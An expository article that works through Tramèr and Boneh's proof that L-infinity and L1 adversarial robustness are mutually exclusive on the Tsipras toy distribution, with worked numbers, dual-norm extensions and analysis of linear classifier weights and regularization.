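# Proofs on Toy Distributions That L-infinity and L1 Robustness Exclude Each Other

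## The two attacks and the distribution used in the proof

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, such as a photograph with noise too faint for a person to notice. Researchers specify what the attacker may do by naming a set of allowed perturbations, usually all changes up to some size under a chosen measure. The most common defence, adversarial training, searches for the worst allowed perturbation of each training input and trains the classifier on the result. This protects against the kind of perturbation used in training, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, pointed out that such defences typically offer no guarantee against other kinds and sometimes make a classifier more vulnerable to them. They asked whether one classifier could resist several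 kinds at once, and proved that for one simple artificial data distribution, no classifier withstands both an attacker who changes every coordinate of the input a little and an attacker who may change a few coordinates a lot.

### Measuring a perturbation

An input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and a perturbation r is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to it. Three norms measure the size of r. The L1 norm, ‖r‖1, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm, ‖r‖2, is the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest absolute value among the entries.

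| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v = (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm a perturbation may have, written ε∞ for the L-infinity norm and ε1 for the L1 norm. An attacker with ε∞ = 0.5 may use u but not v. This attacker can shift all four coordinates by the full 0.5, because only the largest entry counts. An attacker with ε1 = 2 may use either u or v, but changing one coordinate more leaves less of the budget for the others. For a perturbation r with n entries, ‖r‖1 lies between ‖r‖∞ and n times ‖r‖∞. The two norms therefore differ by at most a factor of 4 when there are four entries, but by up to a factor of 10,000 when there are ten thousand, and the two budgets then describe very different attackers.

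An L1 attacker *can* put everything on one coordinate but doesn't have to. The habit of doing so comes partly from the algorithms. Projected gradient descent, a standard way to search for perturbations, repeatedly takes the step that raises the classifier's loss fastest for a step of given size. When the L-infinity norm measures the step, Tramèr and Boneh note, the best step moves every coordinate by the same amount; when the L1 norm does, it moves only the coordinate to which the loss is most sensitive. (They found this so slow for L1 that they wrote an attack which moves many coordinates per step.)

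*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tests whether L1 attacks on image classifiers need large changes to single coordinates. It keeps the L1 budget of three existing attacks and caps how far any one coordinate can move. Across 18 settings with ordinarily trained models, caps of at most 32/255 of the pixel range preserved a median 97% of the attacks' original success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. Results for adversarially trained models were more mixed. "Sparse attack" is therefore a loose name for an L1 attack on images. In the toy distribution below, however, the harmful L1 perturbation is of type v, with the whole budget on a single coordinate.

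### Risk against one attack and against two

Let S be the set of perturbations an attacker may use; for an L-infinity attacker it contains every r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε∞. The robust risk of a classifier f against S is the share of inputs on which some perturbation in S produces an error:

R(f; S) = E[ max over r in S of 1{f(x + r) ≠ y} ]

Here x is the input, y is its true label, E is the average over the data distribution, and 1{…} is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker sees each input and its label before choosing r and may choose a different r each time. Robust accuracy is one minus robust risk. If S contains only the zero perturbation, robust risk is the ordinary error rate, and enlarging S never lowers robust risk.

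With two perturbation sets there are two natural ways to get a single number. Average risk is the mean of the two robust risks:

Ravg(f; S1, S2) = ½ [ R(f; S1) + R(f; S2) ]

Union risk is the robust risk against an attacker who may pick from either set, input by input:

Rmax(f; S1, S2) = R(f; S1 ∪ S2)

Union risk is at least as large as average risk. For any input, let a be 1 if the first attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and define b the same way for the second attack. The union attacker succeeds when either attack does, so the input contributes max(a, b) to union risk and (a + b)/2 to average risk. The maximum of two numbers is never smaller than their mean, so the inequality holds for each input and therefore for the average over all inputs.

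Union risk can be much higher than average risk. Suppose that out of 100 inputs the L-infinity attack breaks 30 and the L1 attack breaks 40. Average risk is 35%, while union risk is 40% if the 30 are all among the 40 and 70% if the two groups don't overlap. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy against any single norm, as *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, notes of its own results. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) evaluates its classifier against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, the classifier keeps 28.40% accuracy against L1 attacks and 18.23% against the union, so more than a third of the images it classified correctly under L1 attack were misclassified under at least one of the other two.

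Tramèr and Boneh regard average risk as the clearer measure of a trade-off between attacks, but consider union risk more natural for security, since a real attacker would not choose between methods at random. Average risk is the better target for an impossibility proof because any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on union risk, whereas the reverse does not hold.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

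Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if every classifier has average risk of at least 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes. They explain this to mean that no model has non-trivial average risk against both types. The formula matches this explanation only when there are two classes.

No perturbation can change the output of a classifier that gives every input the same label, so its robust risk against any attack is its ordinary error rate. When the classes are equally common, this is 1 − 1/|C|. For two classes that is 1/2, which equals the printed threshold of 1/|C|. For ten classes the constant guess is wrong 90% of the time, but the threshold is 10%. If the best classifier on a ten-class problem kept 80% robust accuracy against each attack, the lowest average risk would be 20%, and the attacks would count as mutually exclusive under the formula even though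 that classifier is doing rather well. The definition that matches the intent for any number of classes is that no classifier has a lower average risk than a constant guess. The toy distribution has two classes, so the error doesn't affect the theorem.

With two equally common classes, the condition is equivalent to the two robust accuracies adding up to at most 100%, so a classifier with 90% accuracy against one attack has at most 10% against the other. This is stronger than an ordinary trade-off, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls two attacks mutually exclusive when improving robustness against one inevitably degrades it against the other. Suppose one classifier scores 70% and 50% against two attacks, another scores 50% and 70%, and neither can be improved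 against one attack without doing worse against the other. These attacks fit that paper's definition. But both classifiers have an average risk of 40%, which is better than guessing, so the attacks are not mutually exclusive in the strict sense that the theorem establishes.

Whether L-infinity and L1 robustness exclude each other also depends on the data distribution and the two attack budgets, not only on the norms. When both budgets are zero, there is no attack, so the two kinds of robustness are compatible on any problem that a classifier can solve better than chance.

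### The distribution

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) originally devised the distribution, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, to show that robustness against L-infinity attacks can conflict with ordinary accuracy. In Tramèr and Boneh's notation, each example is generated as follows.

- The label y is +1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each.
- The coordinate x0 equals y with probability p0 and −y with probability 1 − p0, where p0 is at least 0.5.
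- The coordinates x1 to xd are independent draws from N(yη, 1), the normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

An input thus has d + 1 coordinates. (Tsipras and colleagues number them from 1, so their x1 is x0 here.) Given the label, x0 is independent of the other coordinates, and the proof relies on this.

The first coordinate, the concentrated feature, is either +1 or −1 and strongly predicts the label by itself. The other d coordinates are the spread-out features, and each predicts the label only weakly. With d = 10,000 and α = 3, each is normally distributed with mean +0.03 or −0.03 and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches the label only about 51.2% of the time. Together they predict it very well. The average of the d features has mean yη and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean lies η√d = α standard deviations from zero, and its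 sign matches the label with probability Φ(α), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For α = 3 this is 99.87%.

This is why η is set to α/√d. As d grows, each feature becomes weaker, but the features together stay exactly as informative. Tsipras and colleagues therefore take η of at least 3/√d as enough for accuracy above 99%.

They used it to prove a bound for a single attacker, an L-infinity attacker with a budget of at least 2η. Against this attacker, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ · p0/(1 − p0). For p0 = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean data is right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only x0 gets 95% both with and without the attack, as long as the attacker's budget stays below 1. More data would not remove this tradeoff between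 clean and robust accuracy, because it comes from the distribution itself.

Tsipras and colleagues call the value 0.95 fairly arbitrary and say that any p0 below 1 gives qualitatively the same result. Dohmatob's (2019) lecture slides, *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, present the same example with a concentrated feature that is right only 70% of the time.

Tramèr and Boneh kept the distribution and added a second attacker. Tsipras and colleagues had called x0 the "robust" feature and the rest "non-robust", which is reasonable if one considers only L-infinity attacks. Tramèr and Boneh observe that a feature's robustness depends on the perturbation. An L1 attacker can easily rewrite x0 but struggles to change ten thousand coordinates at once. The names "concentrated" and "spread-out" describe the shape of the signal, so they are correct under either attack.

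Tramèr and Boneh say that toy distributions like this one are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize only that current models learn superficial statistics of the data, and that those statistics share some properties with the toy features.

### Theorem 1 and the running example

Tramèr and Boneh prove in Theorem 1 that, on this distribution, the average of any classifier's robust risks against an L-infinity attacker with budget ε∞ = 2η and an L1 attacker with budget ε1 = 2 is at least 1/2. By the inequality above, the union risk is also at least 1/2. The two attacks are mutually exclusive under the definition given earlier.

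Each attack's budget equals the distance between the two classes on one type of feature. A spread-out feature has mean +η under one label and −η under the other, so the distance is 2η. The concentrated feature is either +1 or −1, so the distance is 2.

"Every classifier" means every rule that assigns a label to an input. The theorem covers linear rules, neural networks of any size, and rules written by someone who knows the distribution exactly, so neither more training data nor a better training method can get around it. The bound is tight because the constant guess f(x) = +1 has a robust risk of exactly 1/2 against each attacker.

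To make the sizes concrete, it helps to fix one set of values and keep it throughout.

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| d | 10,000 | number of spread-out features |
| α | 3 | strength of the spread-out features taken together |
| η = α/√d | 0.03 | size of the mean of each spread-out feature |
| p0 | 0.95 | probability that the concentrated feature equals the label |
| ε∞ = 2η | 0.06 | L-infinity budget |
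| ε1 | 2 | L1 budget |

The L-infinity attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.06, which is 6% of the standard deviation of the noise in a spread-out feature. The L1 attacker may make changes whose absolute values add up to at most 2 across all 10,001 coordinates.

Without an attacker, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all the coordinates, giving x0 a weight of ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and each spread-out feature a weight of 2η = 0.06. Its accuracy, calculated from the distribution, is about 99.95%. By Theorem 1, the average of a classifier's robust accuracies against the two attackers is at most 50%, so a classifier with 95% accuracy against the L-infinity attacker can have at most 5% against the L1 attacker.

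## What it costs each attack to flip a concentrated or a spread-out signal

Theorem 1 gives the L1 attacker a budget of 2 and the L-infinity attacker a budget of 0.06. An L-infinity attacker who changes each of the 10,000 spread-out features by the full 0.06 moves them by 600 in total, 300 times the L1 attacker's budget. The L1 attacker can change a single feature by 2, while the L-infinity attacker can change it by only 0.06. Each attacker can therefore ruin one signal but not the other, and the distribution determines how much perturbation that takes.

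Flipping a feature means changing it so that it has the distribution it would have under the opposite label. If a classifier uses only that feature and is right 95% of the time, the flip makes it right 5% of the time, because the feature on inputs labelled +1 is now distributed as it normally is on inputs labelled −1, and vice versa. The cost of a flip in a given norm is the smallest budget that lets the attacker flip the feature on every input.

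### The price in each norm

The concentrated feature x0 is either +1 or −1, so the attacker flips it by adding −2x0. Adding −2y instead would fail on the 5% of inputs where x0 is already −y, because it would produce −3y, a value that never occurs in clean data. The perturbation −2x0 has a single nonzero entry of size 2, so its length is 2 in every Lp norm. No smaller perturbation can flip the feature, because some inputs have to move all the way from +1 to −1.

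A spread-out feature has mean yη, and the attacker flips it by adding −2yη, which is 0.06 in size in the running example. All d of them need this shift. The Lp norm of a vector r, for any p of at least 1, is

‖r‖p = (|r1|^p + … + |rd|^p)^(1/p)

The L1 and L2 norms are the cases p = 1 and p = 2, and the L-infinity norm is the limit as p grows. For d entries of size 2η this gives

cost in Lp = (d · (2η)^p)^(1/p) = 2η · d^(1/p) = 2α · d^(1/p − 1/2)

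where the last step uses η = α/√d. With α = 3 and d = 10,000, the costs are as follows.

| Norm | Flip x0 | Flip x1 to xd |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 10,000 × 0.06 = 600 |
| L4/3 | 2 | 6 × 10,000^(1/4) = 60 |
| L2 | 2 | √(10,000 × 0.06²) = 6 |
| L4 | 2 | 6 × 10,000^(−1/4) = 0.6 |
| L-infinity | 2 | 0.06 |

An attacker cannot flip the spread-out features with a smaller maximum perturbation than the uniform shift, even by changing some inputs more than others. The mean of each feature has to go from yη to −yη, so the perturbations, averaged over all inputs with label y, must equal −2yη in every coordinate. The norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms, so at least one input needs a perturbation at least as large as the uniform shift.

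*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) makes the corresponding observation for two classes of normally distributed data whose means are 2‖μ‖ apart in L2. A shift of 2‖μ‖ along the line between the means turns one class exactly into the other, so no classifier can defend against it. The argument does not depend on a particular norm. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) derives optimal lower bounds for classifying such data under minimal assumptions about what the attacker may do. In the toy distribution, each of the two attackers flips only one part of the input.

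### Two classifiers, each using one signal

Tramèr and Boneh illustrate the conflict with two classifiers from Tsipras and colleagues. One outputs the sign of x0, and the other outputs the sign of the sum of x1 to xd. The following accuracies for the running example are calculated from the distribution.

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity, budget 0.06 | L1, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x0) | 95% | 95% | 0% |
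| sign(x1 + … + xd) | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.86% |

In the first row, an L-infinity attacker can only lower x0 from +1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. An L1 attacker has a budget of 2 and needs just over 1 to push x0 past zero. Applying the flip −2x0 to every input would leave the classifier with 5% accuracy, because it would also correct the inputs on which x0 was already wrong. The attacker knows the label, so they leave those inputs alone, and accuracy drops to 0%.

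For the second row, the sum of the spread-out features has mean 10,000 × 0.03 = 300 in the direction of the label and standard deviation √10,000 = 100. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, which gives the 99.87% found earlier for clean data. The two accuracies under attack are

- L-infinity: every term falls by 0.06, so the mean falls by 600 to −300, and Φ(−3) = 0.13%
- L1: the sum can fall by at most 2, however the attacker divides the budget, and Φ(298/100) = Φ(2.98) = 99.86%

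Each classifier could withstand a much larger budget for the attack it resists. The L-infinity budget would have to grow about 17-fold, to 1, before it could lower the accuracy of sign(x0). The L1 budget would have to reach about 136 to lower the sum classifier's accuracy to 95%, and 300 to lower it to 50%. In Tramèr and Boneh's general statement, the L1 budget for 50% accuracy grows in proportion to √d.

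Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation type, may be robust to neither. Here the two classifiers usually disagree after either attack, so the ensemble needs a rule for choosing between them, and a rule that gives the right answer after one attack gives the wrong answer after the other.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved results about training a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by a margin, on distributions with α of at least 4 and p0 of at most 0.975. (The running example's α of 3 is slightly too small.) Ordinary training gives accuracy above 99% on clean inputs and below 1% under an L-infinity attack with budget 2η. Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks with any budget below 1 gives accuracy p0 with and without the attack. The classifier sign(x0) has the same accuracies, so on this distribution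 L-infinity training gets its robustness from the one feature that an L1 attacker can flip with a budget of 2.

A flip may not count as an adversarial example. Shi and Ding argue that if a perturbation turns a picture of a dog into one that people would call a cat, the classifier that answers "cat" has made no mistake. They propose a separate limit on how far a perturbation may move an input along the direction that really distinguishes the classes.

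I think this has some force against the L-infinity flip. After it, a typical input with label +1 has x0 = +1 and a spread-out sum near −300. Someone who knew the distribution but not about the attack would put the odds at more than three million to one in favour of label −1. After the L1 flip, they would favour the true label by the same odds, because the sum outweighs the wrong x0. So the L1 perturbation looks like an ordinary adversarial example, while the L-infinity one is arguably a change of class spread too thinly to show in any single coordinate. Theorem 1 does not distinguish the two, because it counts any departure from the original label as an error.

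### Norms in dual pairs

Two norms Lp and Lq are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L1 is dual to L-infinity, L4/3 to L4, and L2 to itself. A reviewer of Tramèr and Boneh's paper urged them to discuss dual norms, because earlier work on linear classifiers had found that defending against attacks in one norm leaves a classifier vulnerable to attacks in its dual. In the published version, they state that their analysis extends to every dual pair with p below 2.

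The reason is the exponent of d in the formula for the perturbation size. In Lp the exponent is 1/p − 1/2, which is positive when p is below 2. In Lq it is 1/q − 1/2, and since 1/q = 1 − 1/p, this equals 1/2 − 1/p, the negative of the Lp exponent. As d grows, the perturbation needed to flip the spread-out features therefore grows without limit in Lp and shrinks towards zero in Lq, while flipping x0 takes a perturbation of size 2 in both. For the spread-out features, the product of the Lp and Lq sizes is always (2α)². In the running example this is 36, which is 600 × 0.06 for L1 and L-infinity and 60 × 0.6 for L4/3 and L4.

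An L4/3 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x0, and an L4 attacker with a budget of 0.6 can flip all the spread-out features. The proof of Theorem 1 requires nothing more, so these two attacks are also mutually exclusive. Each is easy to resist alone. The L4 attacker can move x0 by at most 0.6, so sign(x0) keeps its 95% accuracy. The L4/3 attacker does the most damage to the sum by moving every feature by 0.002, which lowers the sum by 20 and leaves the sum classifier with an accuracy of Φ(2.8) = 99.74%.

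The extension describes what happens as d grows, and for pairs of norms close to L2, the effect appears only when d is enormous. With p = 1.8 and q = 2.25, flipping the spread-out features at d = 10,000 takes a perturbation of size 10 in L1.8 or 3.6 in L2.25. An L2.25 perturbation of size 3.6 can also flip x0, so sign(x0) is not robust to it. The L2.25 size needed to flip the spread-out features falls below 1, where sign(x0) is robust, only when d exceeds 6^18, or about 100 trillion.

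### Where the order reverses, and why L2 has no reversal

In L1 the spread-out features are the expensive ones to flip, and in L-infinity the concentrated feature is. The order changes where the two costs are equal:

2α · d^(1/p − 1/2) = 2, so 1/p = 1/2 − ln α / ln d

In the running example, 1/p = 0.5 − 1.099/9.210 = 0.381, so the crossover is at p ≈ 2.6. If α were 1, it would be at exactly 2. It is higher here because the spread-out signal is stronger overall, and flipping it takes an L2 perturbation of size 6, compared with 2 for the concentrated signal. For a fixed α, the crossover moves towards 2 as d grows, and it is about 2.4 with a million features.

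The exponent of d changes sign at L2, where it is zero, so flipping the spread-out features takes a perturbation of size 2α = 6 however many there are. L2 is its own dual, so the "pair" is a single norm, which can put the sizes needed to flip the two signals in only one order. A defender against L2 attacks also doesn't have to choose between the two classifiers above, because the sum classifier is more accurate than sign(x0) at every budget. An L2 attacker with budget ε2 lowers the sum classifier's accuracy to Φ(3 − ε2), which is 97.7% at a budget of 1 and 84.1% at a budget of 2. The accuracy of sign(x0) starts at 95% and falls to zero once the budget passes 1.

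Rotating the coordinate axes does not change L2 length, but it can turn a concentrated signal into a spread-out one. Shi and Ding compare a class mean at (μ, 0, …, 0) with one at (μ, μ, …, μ)/√d, with equal normal noise in every direction. The two problems differ only by a rotation, so the best possible L2 robustness is the same in both. Sparsity matters only to a method that favours particular axes. When Shi and Ding trained a support vector machine in 361 dimensions and kept only its ten largest weights, it worked almost as well as the ideal classifier on the first problem and failed on the second. (They used their stricter definition of an attack, with the cap along the signal direction.) *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) similarly found that, for linear classifiers, L-infinity robustness favours sparse weights, while its measure of L2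 robustness does not depend on sparsity.

Flipping x0 takes a perturbation of size 2 in any norm, including L2, so robustness to an L2 budget of 2 and robustness to an L-infinity budget of 0.06 also exclude each other on this distribution.

### How many features the signal has to cover

Suppose the spread-out signal covers only k of the 10,000 coordinates instead of all of them. Each of the k has mean yα/√k, and the rest are pure noise. The sum of the k features still predicts the label with accuracy Φ(α), whatever k is. Flipping the signal takes an Lp perturbation of size 2α · k^(1/p − 1/2), which is 2α/√k in L-infinity and 2α√k in L1.

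*Robust Linear Regression* (2023) analyzes a parallel case for models that predict a number instead of a class. The true weights are 1 on s coordinates and 0 elsewhere, and an attack of strength r adds r²s² to the true model's error in L-infinity, r²s in L2 and r² in L1. Because the signal grows with s, we rescale the weights to a fixed L2 length, which divides each figure by s and gives r²s, r² and r²/s. Spreading a signal of fixed strength over more coordinates therefore makes L-infinity attacks more harmful and L1 attacks less harmful, and doesn't change the effect of L2 attacks.

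In the classification problem, the number k of features carrying the spread-out signal matters because the L-infinity attacker can also change x0. An attacker with a budget of 2α/√k, enough to flip those k features, can move x0 by the same amount. The classifier sign(x0) is robust to this attack only if 2α/√k < 1, which means k > 4α². For α = 3, k must exceed 36.

| k | Mean of each feature | L-infinity cost | L1 cost | sign(x0) under the L-infinity budget that flips the k features | Sign of the sum under L1, budget 2 |
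|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0% | 84.13% |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 0% | 99.02% |
| 25 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 30 | 0% | 99.53% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 60 | 95% | 99.74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 600 | 95% | 99.86% |

With k = 1, the "spread-out" signal is a single strong coordinate, and flipping it takes a perturbation of size 6 in every norm. For larger k, the L1 column barely changes, because the sum classifier is robust to a budget of 2 even with only nine features, and the L-infinity side sets the limit.

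At k = 36 or below, the L-infinity attacker has a budget of at least 1, enough to move x0 to 0 on every input while also shifting the means of the k features to 0. The perturbed input then carries no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than 50% against this attacker, even one that ignores L1 robustness. Theorem 1 still holds, but the L1 attacker is no longer needed to explain the failure. The two kinds of robustness conflict only when the signal is spread over enough coordinates that the L-infinity attacker can flip it with a budget below 1, which is too small to move x0 to 0. The number of coordinates required depends on the strength of the signal, and is more than 4 for α = 1 and more than 400 for α = 10.

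## Linear classifiers: why L1 and L-infinity robustness want opposite weights

The two classifiers compared so far each use one signal and ignore the other. A linear classifier can use both, in any proportion. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total:

g(x) = w·x + b

Here w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of wj·xj over all coordinates, and b is a constant called the bias. For these classifiers, one can calculate the damage from any attack exactly. L1 and L-infinity attacks do the most damage to classifiers with opposite kinds of weights, which gives a short proof of Theorem 1 for linear classifiers.

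### How far an attack can move a linear score

Adding a perturbation r to the input changes the score by w·r, whatever x is. The classifier is right when y·g(x) is positive, so the attacker wants to push y·g(x) down as far as the budget allows. Hölder's inequality limits how far that is:

|w·r| ≤ ‖r‖p · ‖w‖q for any two dual norms Lp and Lq

For an L-infinity attack the proof takes one line. Replacing every |rj| by the largest of them gives

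|Σ wj rj| ≤ Σ |wj| |rj| ≤ max |rj| · Σ |wj| = ‖r‖∞ · ‖w‖1

and swapping the roles of w and r gives the L1 case. Attackers can reach both limits. An L-infinity attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that hurts, which lowers y·g(x) by ε‖w‖1. An L1 attacker puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, which lowers it by ε‖w‖∞. An L2 attacker moves the input along the weight vector itself and lowers it by ε‖w‖2.

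In general, a perturbation of norm 1 can change a linear classifier's score by up to ‖w‖*, the dual norm of the weights. An attack with budget ε can therefore lower y·g(x) by up to ε‖w‖*, so the classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which y·g(x) exceeds ε‖w‖*.

The sum of absolute weights can be large when there are many coordinates, even if each weight is small. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, 2018) trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in 784-pixel MNIST images. It classified 98.20% of clean images correctly, but none after an attacker moved every pixel by up to 0.25, an eighth of the range from −1 to 1.

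### A few large weights or many equal ones

The three weight vectors below have 10,000 entries each and the same L2 length.

| Weights | ‖w‖1 (loss per unit of L-infinity budget) | ‖w‖2 | ‖w‖∞ (loss per unit of L1 budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 weights of 0.1, the rest 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 weights of 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

The L1 and L-infinity norms multiply to 1 in every row. This is the smallest product possible for a vector of L2 length 1, because Σ wj² is at most max |wj| · Σ |wj|, so ‖w‖1 · ‖w‖∞ is at least ‖w‖2². Making one loss smaller therefore raises the minimum possible value of the other. A classifier could still have both kinds of robustness if the signal is strong enough to survive both losses.

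The best weights depend on how much each feature adds to the score compared with how much an attack can remove. An L-infinity attack can lower y·g(x) by ε∞ for each unit of weight, whichever feature the weight is on. In the running example, ε∞ is 0.06. A unit of weight on a spread-out feature adds only 0.03 to the average of y·g(x), less than the attack can remove, while a unit on x0 adds 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The best weights against this attack are therefore non-zero on only a few strong features.

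An L1 attack reduces a linear classifier's margin in proportion to its largest weight. Raising a smaller weight doesn't increase this loss until that weight becomes the largest, so a classifier should use every feature that helps at all, and use them about equally. Relying on x0 is a bad choice here because, once x0 has the largest weight, each further unit of weight adds 0.9 to the margin but lets the attack subtract 2 more.

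### Training against noise and penalizing weights

Practitioners usually keep weights small by regularization, which adds a penalty on their size to the training loss. Choosing the norm for that penalty amounts to choosing which attacker to defend against. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved this for support vector machines in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. These classifiers minimize the hinge loss, max(1 − y·g(x), 0), which is zero when an example is on the right side by a margin of at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1.

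Xu and colleagues let an adversary add noise δi to each training example i, as long as the norms of all the δi add up to at most c. Training against the worst such noise is equivalent to solving

minimize over w and b: c‖w‖* + Σ max(1 − yi·g(xi), 0)

where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that measures the noise. L-infinity noise therefore gives an L1 penalty, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. L1 noise gives an L-infinity penalty, which tends to make weights equal, and L2 noise gives the L2 penalty of the standard machine.

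This holds because noise can't raise the hinge loss by more than it lowers y·g(x), so a total budget of c adds at most c‖w‖* to the loss. The adversary can add the full amount by using the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong. The theorem's main condition, that no linear classifier separates the two classes in the training data, guarantees that such an example exists for every choice of weights. If the classes are separable, the adversary may have to use part of the budget to remove an example's margin before the loss starts to rise.

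The other condition, the shared budget, matters more here because robust risk assumes an attacker with a full budget for each input. If each of m training examples gets its own budget c, the perturbation norms can add up to mc, and the penalty coefficient can be that large too. Xu and colleagues consider per-example budgets too conservative for noise, but they are the correct model for an attacker who alters inputs one at a time. Their exact equivalence therefore applies to a weaker adversary than the one in Theorem 1.

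*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) covers training data that a linear classifier *can* separate and gives each example a full budget. It starts from a known result in robust optimization. If the smallest value of y·g(x) on the training data is m, every training example stays correctly classified as long as ε‖w‖* is less than m, so the largest budget the classifier withstands is m/‖w‖*. Multiplying w and b by a positive constant changes no prediction, so one can set m to 1. The most robust linear classifier is then the one with the smallest dual norm among those with y·g(x) ≥ 1 on every training example.

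Faghri and colleagues then combined this with earlier work on which separating classifier a training algorithm ends up with:

| Training algorithm | What one step changes | Attack that the result resists best |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | Only the weight with the largest gradient | L-infinity |
| Gradient descent | Each weight in proportion to its gradient | L2 |
| Sign gradient descent | Every weight by the same amount | L1 |

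Although an attacker's sign steps on the input produce L-infinity perturbations, training with sign steps on the weights produces evenly sized weights, which resist L1 perturbations. This result holds in the limit of long training, for the exponential loss and suitably bounded step sizes. It doesn't cover a bias term unless one adds a constant feature to the data. It also applies only to the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee any particular robust accuracy on new ones.

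### The best weights when the data are normal

If one knows the distribution, one can work out the best weights for new inputs. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two classes of normally distributed data with means +μ and −μ and independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. When the classes are equally common and there is no bias, a linear classifier has robust accuracy

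Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / ‖w‖2 )

For an L-infinity attacker, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights. If each weight has the same sign as its mean, the numerator becomes Σ |wj| (|μj| − ε). A feature whose mean is smaller than ε in absolute value can only lower this sum, so its weight should be zero. The best weights on the remaining features have magnitudes proportional to |μj| − ε. This operation is called soft-thresholding, and Dobriban and colleagues prove that applying it to the mean is optimal among linear classifiers, even when one class is more common than the other. Against L2 attacks with equally common classes, they find that the best weights equal μ, as they would without an attack, so L2 robustness does not reduce clean accuracy.

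The L1 case follows from the same formula. For any norm, the best weights are what remains of μ after the attacker has moved it as close to zero (in L2 distance) as the budget allows. An L-infinity attacker shrinks every entry by up to ε. An L1 attacker lowers the largest entries to a common ceiling, with the cuts adding up to ε, so the largest weights end up equal.

For a numerical case, we can replace x0 in the running example with a normal feature of mean y and variance 1 and keep the rest unchanged. The mean vector then has one entry of 1 and 10,000 entries of 0.03, which gives the following results.

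| Weights chosen for | Weight on x0 | Weight on each spread-out feature | Accuracy under L-infinity, budget 0.06 | Accuracy under L1, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, budget 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 | 82.6% | 15.9% |
| L1, budget 2 | 0.0299 | 0.0299 | 0.14% | 99.86% |

The L1-optimal classifier treats x0, whose mean is 33 times larger than the others, as just one more feature among 10,001.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) adapts an earlier proof that, on normal data of this kind, the best linear classifier against a single L-infinity attacker is also the best of all classifiers. The toy distribution doesn't satisfy the normality assumption, because its x0 takes only the values +1 and −1.

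### Spam, malware and handwritten digits

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested the L1 half of the duality on security data. They measured how evenly a classifier spreads its weights by

E = ‖w‖1 / (d‖w‖∞)

with d the number of features. E is 1 when all weights have the same absolute value and 1/d when only one is non-zero. For weights with a given sum of absolute values, the L1 attacker's damage is inversely proportional to E.

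Even weights have a practical drawback, which is that none of them are zero, so the classifier has to compute every feature. Demontis and colleagues wanted classifiers that would also run cheaply on mobile devices. They proposed an "octagonal" penalty that mixes the two norms,

(1 − ρ)‖w‖1 + ρ‖w‖∞

where ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger ρ gives up sparsity for security. They compared it with four other support vector machines, which used an L2 penalty (the standard machine), an L-infinity penalty, an L1 penalty, and the elastic net, a mixture of L1 and squared L2.

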